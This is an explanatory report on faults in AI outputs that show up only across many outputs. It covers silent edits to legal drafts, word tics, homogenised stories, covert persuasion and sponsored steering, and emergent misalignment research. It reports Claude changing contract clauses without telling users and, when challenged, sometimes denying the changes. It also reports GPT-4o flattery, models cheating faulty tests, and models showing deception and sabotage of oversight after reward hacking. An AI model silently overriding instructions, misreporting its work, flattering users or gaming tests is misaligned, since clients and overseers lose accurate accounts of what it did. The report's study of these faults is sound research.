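The two Claude models changed legal drafts most often, in 70.8% of cases, against 19.9% for the other models. The 70.8% is probably based on about 24 drafts, since the 145 requests were spread over 12 business areas, so it is much less certain than the overall gap. AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells AI to businesses and competes with Anthropic, and deciding whether a model altered an instruction or carried it out sensibly is partly a matter of judgement. Still, a few doubtful calls are unlikely to explain an overall gap as large as 36% against 5.8%.

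Some of the changes may have been wise. A lawyer might well soften a harsh clause, but would tell the client. A client who isn't told has to compare the draft with the original request line by line, and has little reason to do so when the contract reads well. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of its changes over four turns of conversation, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in about three quarters of cases. In a fifth, it deflected the question, denied making the change or kept its caveats in the text.

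## Which faults show only across many outputs?

A client who compares a contract with the original request can find a clause that Claude changed without saying so, but can't tell from one contract how often this happens. AlShikh found out by counting across 145 requests. Some faults are only a matter of frequency. A reviewer can rightly approve one chatbot story that ends with a sunrise, but if half of the chatbot's stories end that way, each one still passes the same review.

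One such fault is *quality drift*, a gradual, unintended change in a model's outputs across versions or over time. Another is *homogenisation*, in which many outputs converge on the same style or content. Reviewers can't detect either by reading a single output more carefully, because they need to compare it with others.

Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers from a chatbot, and a new version uses it 175% more often. Someone who reads 20 answers a day would see the word about every 50 days with the old version and every 18 days with the new one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. A company would have to search about 9,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. A company with millions of conversations on file can easily do this, but only if someone thinks to search for that word.

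### Goblins in ChatGPT

The 175% comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by that much after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of the two words asked colleagues to include them in the check. At the time, the figures didn't look especially alarming.

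Ordinary evaluations missed the habit because they score each answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and an answer that mentions a goblin can still get full marks. OpenAI contrasts this with faults that make a test score drop suddenly and can be traced to a particular change.

Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the company compared different groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a "Nerdy" one with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

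OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same tasks during training. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. An unbiased reward would do so in about half.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in answers given with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. Answers reused as training examples can also pass the habit to the next model, and OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

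The evidence about the Nerdy reward is strong, but the explanation for the spread is less certain, because a separate change that favoured whimsical language everywhere could also have made both rates rise together. Training two copies of the model, one with the reward and one without, would be a better test. GPT-5.5 fits OpenAI's account, since it never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

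OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

Mentions of goblins do little harm and are unusually easy to count. If a model became slightly too confident from one version to the next, searching for a single word would not reveal the change.

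### A flattering update that passed its tests

Before releasing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI collected results across many conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

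| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

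The trial covered enough conversations to show a change in how often the model flattered users, but it recorded ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. Counting how often the model praised bad plans would have been more useful. A single "great idea" may be deserved, and the user who receives it can't see that nearly everyone else gets the same praise. Expert testers are better placed to notice because they can compare the model with earlier versions they have used.

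Some of the replies were also bad on their own. OpenAI says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A careful reader could have objected to such replies after a single conversation, which may be one reason the fault was noticed so fast. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

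### Worse answers from an unchanged model

The goblins and the flattery were *training faults*, which become part of the model. A *serving fault* leaves the trained model unchanged and occurs in the software, hardware or settings used to run it.

Anthropic had several serving faults in August and September 2025. Users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, but the problem at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. It adds that Anthropic admitted taking too long to notice the problems internally.

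*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a company notice saying that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing impact in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. When a fault affects so few requests, a user who tries again after a poor answer will usually get a better one. Language models' answers vary between attempts anyway, so the poor answer looks like bad luck.

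Complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had a similar history. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, because long waits made the program appear frozen. This change was deliberate and announced, so it wasn't drift, but Anthropic later called it the wrong trade-off.

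On 26 March, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working, but increasingly without memory of why it had made its choices. The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its text short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

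These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The company credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

A decline in Claude Code's work can go unexplained for weeks, even though people can run and test the software it writes, which makes for fairly strict checks. Complaints are probably more useful when work can be checked, though, because a programmer can send in the code that failed, while someone who finds Claude's poems a little flatter than last month's has much less evidence to send.

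Serving faults are also easier to undo than training faults. Anthropic could reverse a setting or fix a bug without retraining a model. To remove a training fault, a company has to go back to an older model or train a new one, and the fault may already be in the new model's training data.

### Stories about lighthouse keepers

A model can be repetitive from the day of its release, but someone who asks it for only one story can't see the repetition and has no reason to object. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked each of four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 5,000 stories, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 results, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's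 Secret".

The name Elias was about 900 times as common in these stories as in recent published novels. To look for a cause, Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of one of the four models, an OLMo 3 model. The 11 words appeared in only about 4% of the stories used in its later training, and were more common in the data for preference training (8.0%) and reinforcement learning (10.9%) than in the examples for imitation (3.0%). As with the goblins, a small part of the training material may have had a large effect. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving harmless figures such as lighthouse keepers, but they haven't tested this.

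Such a bare request tends to produce a model's default story, and people who give more detail may get more variety. However, the researchers saw similar behaviour with more complex requests, though they give no figures for it.

Counting particular words works only once someone knows which words to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, avoid this by calculating the probability that two characters picked at random from all the stories share a first name:

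collision rate = Σ c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of named characters, c is the number with a particular name, and Σ adds up the results for all names. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elias and the rest all have different names, the rate is 20 × 19 / (100 × 99), or 3.8%. Across 20 models, the average rate was 7.3%.

Giving the models a list of banned names mostly moved the repetition to new names, more of which were invented. A reviewer who checked only for Elias and Elara would have thought the problem was solved. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had far more success when a model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed several sets to choose from, which cut the collision rate by 89% on average. Tracking names that were already common raised the reduction to 95%. Most of this repetition can therefore be removed one story at a time, but checking that the method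 has worked requires counting names across stories.

### How similar is too similar?

Names are an extreme case. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, with 50 answers to each request from every model. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. To compare answers, they used an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents a text's content. The similarity of two texts with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

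similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Texts with nearly the same content have a similarity score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models' answers, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The page's owner might well object to finding the motto on a rival's page, which would make the duplication a hidden flaw that nobody could discover by reading the motto alone.

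A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but the current text of the paper calls this only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In contrast, 61% of the pairs reported by Jiang and colleagues scored above 0.8, even with a setting intended to increase variety. The convergence is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared.

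The best-known example, metaphors about time, also needs a comparison with people. In a fresh sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so a model that repeats it may simply reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them, because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Of the 12 topics they tested, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

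In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared short stories by ten models with human stories written from the same 44 prompts, taken from a Reddit forum for amateur writers. To limit copying, they chose pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. An automated method took one story as a reference and picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. In a sample of 100 comparisons, it agreed with human judges 82% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

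When a human story and a model's story were compared with a reference written by a model, the human story was closer to the reference only 9–17% of the time. When the reference was by a person, another person's story was still closer only 31% of the time, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another human's. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on a kind of average story. Any one of their stories can resemble human work, but as a set they lack the variety of human stories.

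The comparison slightly favours people because the human stories came from many authors, and one person who wrote several might also repeat favourite themes. That can't fully explain the result, since stories from different models were also more alike than stories from different people. Patterns in a model's writing reach far more readers than those in one author's. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update.

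### Better stories, less variety

AI can reduce variety even when people do the writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. Some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, some for up to five, and the rest had no AI. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

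| Compared with no AI | One idea offered | Up to five ideas offered |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, such as suitability for publication | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The similarity measure compares a story's embedding with the average for the other stories in its group. The increases are small in absolute terms, but they equal roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group without AI.

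Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more novel, although the stories were more similar to one another. Each reader saw only six, two from each setting, and had to judge novelty against whatever else they had read. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the collection becomes narrower. The effect may be weaker in ordinary use, because every idea in the experiment came from one model given a fixed prompt for each setting. Writers who describe what they want would probably get more varied suggestions.

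### Pictures that drift towards the same scenes

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied what image and language models produce in a loop when no person steps in. One model drew a picture from a text, another described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from the description. The researchers ran this loop 700 times for 100 rounds each. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

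The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". Someone who compared the first and last pictures of a single run would see that the prime minister had gone, but would have to look at many runs to see that unrelated subjects ended up as the same few kinds of scene.

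The exact number of groups is uncertain. The researchers found 12 when they pooled all the runs, but between 14 and 20 at each level of randomness when they analysed the levels separately. The general pattern is more certain, since it also appeared with other combinations of models. In longer runs, the pictures sometimes switched abruptly from one generic scene to another after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. Hintze largely blames the training images, which reflect what people choose to photograph.

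People converge in similar conditions. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, stories and pictures passed from person to person drifted towards what the participants already expected. Hintze and colleagues argue that AI loops lose variety more completely, but their comparison relies on earlier studies in which people did different tasks. The models were also fairly old, and few studios would let a loop run for 100 rounds without checking the images. The experiment shows which way these models drift when left alone, but it didn't measure how alike published concept art has become.

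### What caught each fault, and how long it took

| Fault | Source of the fault | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Training | User feedback and monitoring after release | 3 days to recognise, about 5 to reverse |
| Goblins | Training | Complaints about tone, word counts, then comparisons between versions and personalities | About 4 months from the first count to the cause |
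| Longest Claude Sonnet 4 bug | Serving | User complaints | 30 days |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Product setting | User complaints | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Product bug | User complaints, then an internal investigation | 15 days |
| Length limit in Claude Code | Standing instruction | Removing instructions one at a time and retesting | 4 days |

OpenAI caught the flattery quickly because the change was large and reached everyone at about the same time. The length limit was also discovered within days, but Anthropic was already investigating other complaints by then. Faults that affected few requests or grew slowly lasted longer.

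Complaints usually came first, but they were vague. Complaints about "overfamiliar" replies led to the discovery about goblins only because one researcher suggested checking for the word "goblin", and reports that Claude had got worse had several causes. Companies needed counts or comparisons to find out what had changed. The table leaves out faults that nobody caught, so typical delays may be longer than it shows.

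Complaints are much less likely to expose homogenisation, because a person who receives one pleasant story has nothing to report. Researchers found it by comparing hundreds or thousands of outputs. Doshi and Hauser published their warning in July 2024, and the models that put a lighthouse in half their stories were on sale in April 2026.

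## Can a hidden slant or a trained-in fault pass through loosely judged work?

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a novel and enjoys it can't see that the chatbot steers everyone else to the same publisher. As with the lighthouse stories, each answer can be acceptable on its own even when the answers together are slanted. Sometimes the company that runs the chatbot wants the slant, perhaps because an advertiser has paid for it, and sometimes the model picked it up in training without anyone choosing it. A developer who discovers an accidental slant will usually want to remove it, but a company that earns money from one has little reason to look for it.

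Training can also leave a broader fault. A model that learns to give poor advice about cars may start to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side or the other. People whose suggestions favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in its favour. Suggestions critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

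Haste explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who hurried were more affected, but the effect also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on the post. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

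When the assistant shared a participant's view, only 10% of participants disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When it opposed their view, 30% disagreed. But the question combined balance with reasonableness, and someone might see that the suggestions were one-sided and still find them reasonable, so more people may have noticed the slant than these figures suggest.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps explain how writers can miss a slant in their own text. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer can honestly approve every sentence of such a draft without noticing the arguments that never came up.

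*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a later repeat of the experiment on more subjects by members of the same research group. The two experiments involved 2,582 people and are described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

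Participants in the 2023 study reported their earlier views only afterwards. In the second of the new experiments, researchers recorded participants' views weeks beforehand and again found a shift towards the assistant's side, this time on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so how long the shift lasts is unknown.

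Other warnings have worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 people about economic policy. It was less persuasive when people had been warned that it was biased. Some of the warnings said that its training data favoured the opposing political party, which probably gave people a stronger reason to resist than a general notice of bias. ChatGPT was also arguing openly, so people knew which statements to distrust.

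### Sponsored books and products

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

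| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

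The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when their chatbot openly promoted the books, and 14.6% did when it was told to hide the promotion. Hiding the promotion also cut its effect, measured as the increase over the search page, by about half.

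The models rarely invented anything. When they promoted sponsored books openly, they wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats mainly to the other books. Shoppers can check a chatbot's claims about a book, but they can't easily tell that it has made the alternatives sound dull.

The experiment also tested whether the slant was a hidden flaw, meaning one that people would object to if they knew about it. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and about a third in each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had initially kept it.

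Most people therefore didn't object enough to give up the book. They had little reason to, since the titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade and the sponsored ones were picked at random. Someone who learned that a chatbot had steered them towards an expensive loan would have more reason to object.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested advertising in more varied work, such as writing stories, meal plans and cover letters. Their chatbot worked relevant products into its answers. Between two-thirds and 88% of the participants who received these answers noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. When the answers carried a "Sponsored" link, about half of the participants said they hadn't noticed it.

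People rated a GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than one without advertising. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are imprecise. An AI judge, by contrast, gave answers with advertising lower marks in all eight categories of a standard test. The judge was grading a smaller model's answers to different questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that an AI judge may sometimes penalise a slant that people like.

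### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The slant was unusually likely to work in these experiments, because most participants were writing about the slanted subject or shopping for the promoted goods. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slant in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states and had them use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

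The researchers then divided 3,160 participants into groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these other groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

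Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, covert argument shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Part of the difference arose because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

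The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People gave their opinions straight after the open conversation, but the covert arguments might have come weeks earlier. The covert effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, though the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

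An earlier test on the same platform shows how much the setting matters. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot similarly instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and most of the shift remained three weeks later. The initial shift was close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found for their favourable writing assistant.

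A hidden slant therefore seems to have a modest effect on people working on its subject and very little on everyone else. A charity that uses a slanted assistant to draft a report on basic income is probably at more risk than someone who hears about basic income from it while planning a household budget.

People didn't entirely miss the covert arguments either. On a five-point scale, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This small average difference could mean that a few people clearly noticed or that many were faintly suspicious.

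Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained, and a company that pushed harder might have more effect but would be easier to catch. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where it was hard to miss. The covert effect could matter in a very close election, though the researchers would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

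### Slants that nobody chose

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that talking to a chatbot shifted people's opinions even when the chatbot had no instructions to persuade them. The effect was stronger among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. These shifts don't prove that the chatbot was slanted, because a balanced conversation that supplies new facts can also change minds.

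An accidental slant is probably harder to find than a deliberate one, since no instruction or contract records it. OpenAI could count the mentions of goblins that spread unintentionally through ChatGPT's answers, but a habit of presenting one side's arguments first has no telltale word to count. A slant affects the user in the same way whether or not anyone intended it, and the results from writing assistants give a rough idea of how much influence it might have.

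### What models learn from bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied how a narrow fault can spread. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones, which contained more technical detail. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set, then asked the copies 44 questions that had little to do with the training.

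When a model trained on incorrect car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training leads to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects.

| Training | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Correct advice | None |
| Obviously wrong advice | Yes |
| Subtly wrong advice | Yes, slightly more |
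| A mixture of correct and wrong answers | Depends on the share of wrong answers |
| Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers | Yes |
| Text written by people | Only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent |
| Reward hacking on real coding tasks | Not broadly, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

Scoring may explain part of the difference between subtle and obvious errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. Even so, subtly wrong advice did at least as much damage, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to approve it.

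Mathematics and science were among the eight subjects, and wrong answers in them caused about as much wider misbehaviour as wrong advice on health or money. The damage doesn't seem to depend on whether the subject has an answer key, though having one helps a developer keep wrong answers out of the training data. A program can reject faulty arithmetic, while subtly bad career advice may get through unless an expert reads it.

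These experiments differed considerably from ordinary training. GPT-4o was a large commercial model at the time, but in the main experiments every training answer was deliberately wrong. The grader in the reinforcement learning experiment also rewarded answers for being wrong, whereas a reviewer who misses errors only fails to penalise them. The study shows that a narrow fault can spread in a large model, but it doesn't show that the advice people approve in practice contains enough errors to cause that spread.

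The wider fault may also be easier to notice than the original one. A driver could follow subtly bad advice about an engine for months, but few people would overlook a suggestion to rob a bank. The wider fault can also be easy to repair once the developer knows about it. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misbehaviour, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also notes several quick ways to realign such a model.

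### Cheating on faulty tests

Wider misbehaviour can also start in work with strict checks, if the checks are faulty. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, and gave it hints about ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse on unrelated evaluations, while models that never learned to cheat did not. One evaluation gave a trading assistant the chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

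Wang and colleagues found no broad misbehaviour after reward hacking on real coding tasks, so the two studies partly disagree. They used different models and evaluations, and the problems in Jose and Stastny's study were designed to induce cheating, which may have made its effect stronger. Jose and Stastny also cite earlier reports of wider misbehaviour after training on examples of reward hacking and even on aesthetic preferences, which are much closer to loosely judged work.

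When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but misbehaved elsewhere no more than models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes partly from learning to do something the model has been taught to regard as wrong. Another team tried the same remedy on other models and found no measurable benefit, so it may not work everywhere.

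### Faults that questions don't reveal

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. In its answers, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it when challenged and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't seen the documents. Its average scores on ten measures of misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

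The researchers had asked the model about its beliefs, and its answers falsely reassured them about what it would learn next. An ordinary user has even less evidence, since someone who wants help with a cover letter won't first run ten tests of misbehaviour.

Looking inside the model may help detect such faults. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to compare GPT-4o before and after the bad training. One feature, which they linked to a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the faulty models. It sometimes revealed a problem before the models' answers did.

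The researchers found this feature by studying models they had deliberately made faulty, so they knew which models should look different. Someone investigating a commercial model for an unknown fault wouldn't have that advantage. A feature linked to a toxic persona may also look normal in a model that is polite but favours one publisher.

Velez and colleagues suggest a check for slants that doesn't need access to the model's internals. Independent auditors could regularly put the same questions to a chatbot and look for answers that become more political. The same approach could work for recommendations. If a publisher supplies a fifth of a catalogue but a chatbot recommends its books more than half the time, a few dozen requests should reveal the slant.

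## Are there fewer hidden flaws where answers can be checked?

If loose standards are what let flaws through, code should have fewer hidden flaws than copy or advice. A programmer can run code and see whether it gives the right result, while an auditor looking for a slant has to decide what to count.

A software test compares a program's results with the expected ones, but only for the inputs it tries. Suppose a shop wants free postage on orders of $50 or more, and its tests try orders of $20 and $80. Code that waives postage only above $50 passes both tests but overcharges a customer who spends exactly $50. The tests also don't show whether the next programmer will understand the code.

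### Passing the tests and passing review

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked 15 AI-written code changes by hand for five kinds of fault: errors in the main function, thin tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in the code. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change usable. Changes that had passed all the human-written tests still needed 26 minutes on average, and each needed at least 15 minutes.

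That study was small, and METR's own staff made the judgements. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes to merge into a shared project) from three well-known Python projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. After adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

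The adjustment relies on 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

The maintainers' judgement is a fairly loose standard too. They rejected almost a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that some of the rejected AI changes were no worse than code already in use. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than matters of taste. In those cases the change didn't fix the underlying problem, and the tests alone didn't reveal it.

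Test scores also rose faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, by nearly 10 points a year. This could mean that models were improving mainly at what the tests cover, but the evidence is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year and could easily have been due to chance.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model also had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions would probably have solved many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

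### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

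In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description never mentioned.

METR found much less of this. Its maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one. Much of the difference is probably because OpenAI looked at problems that a good model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be more common.

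OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's reasoning included memorized details of a later version of the software, among them an option that the tests required but the description left out. Such a solution may be good code, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem.

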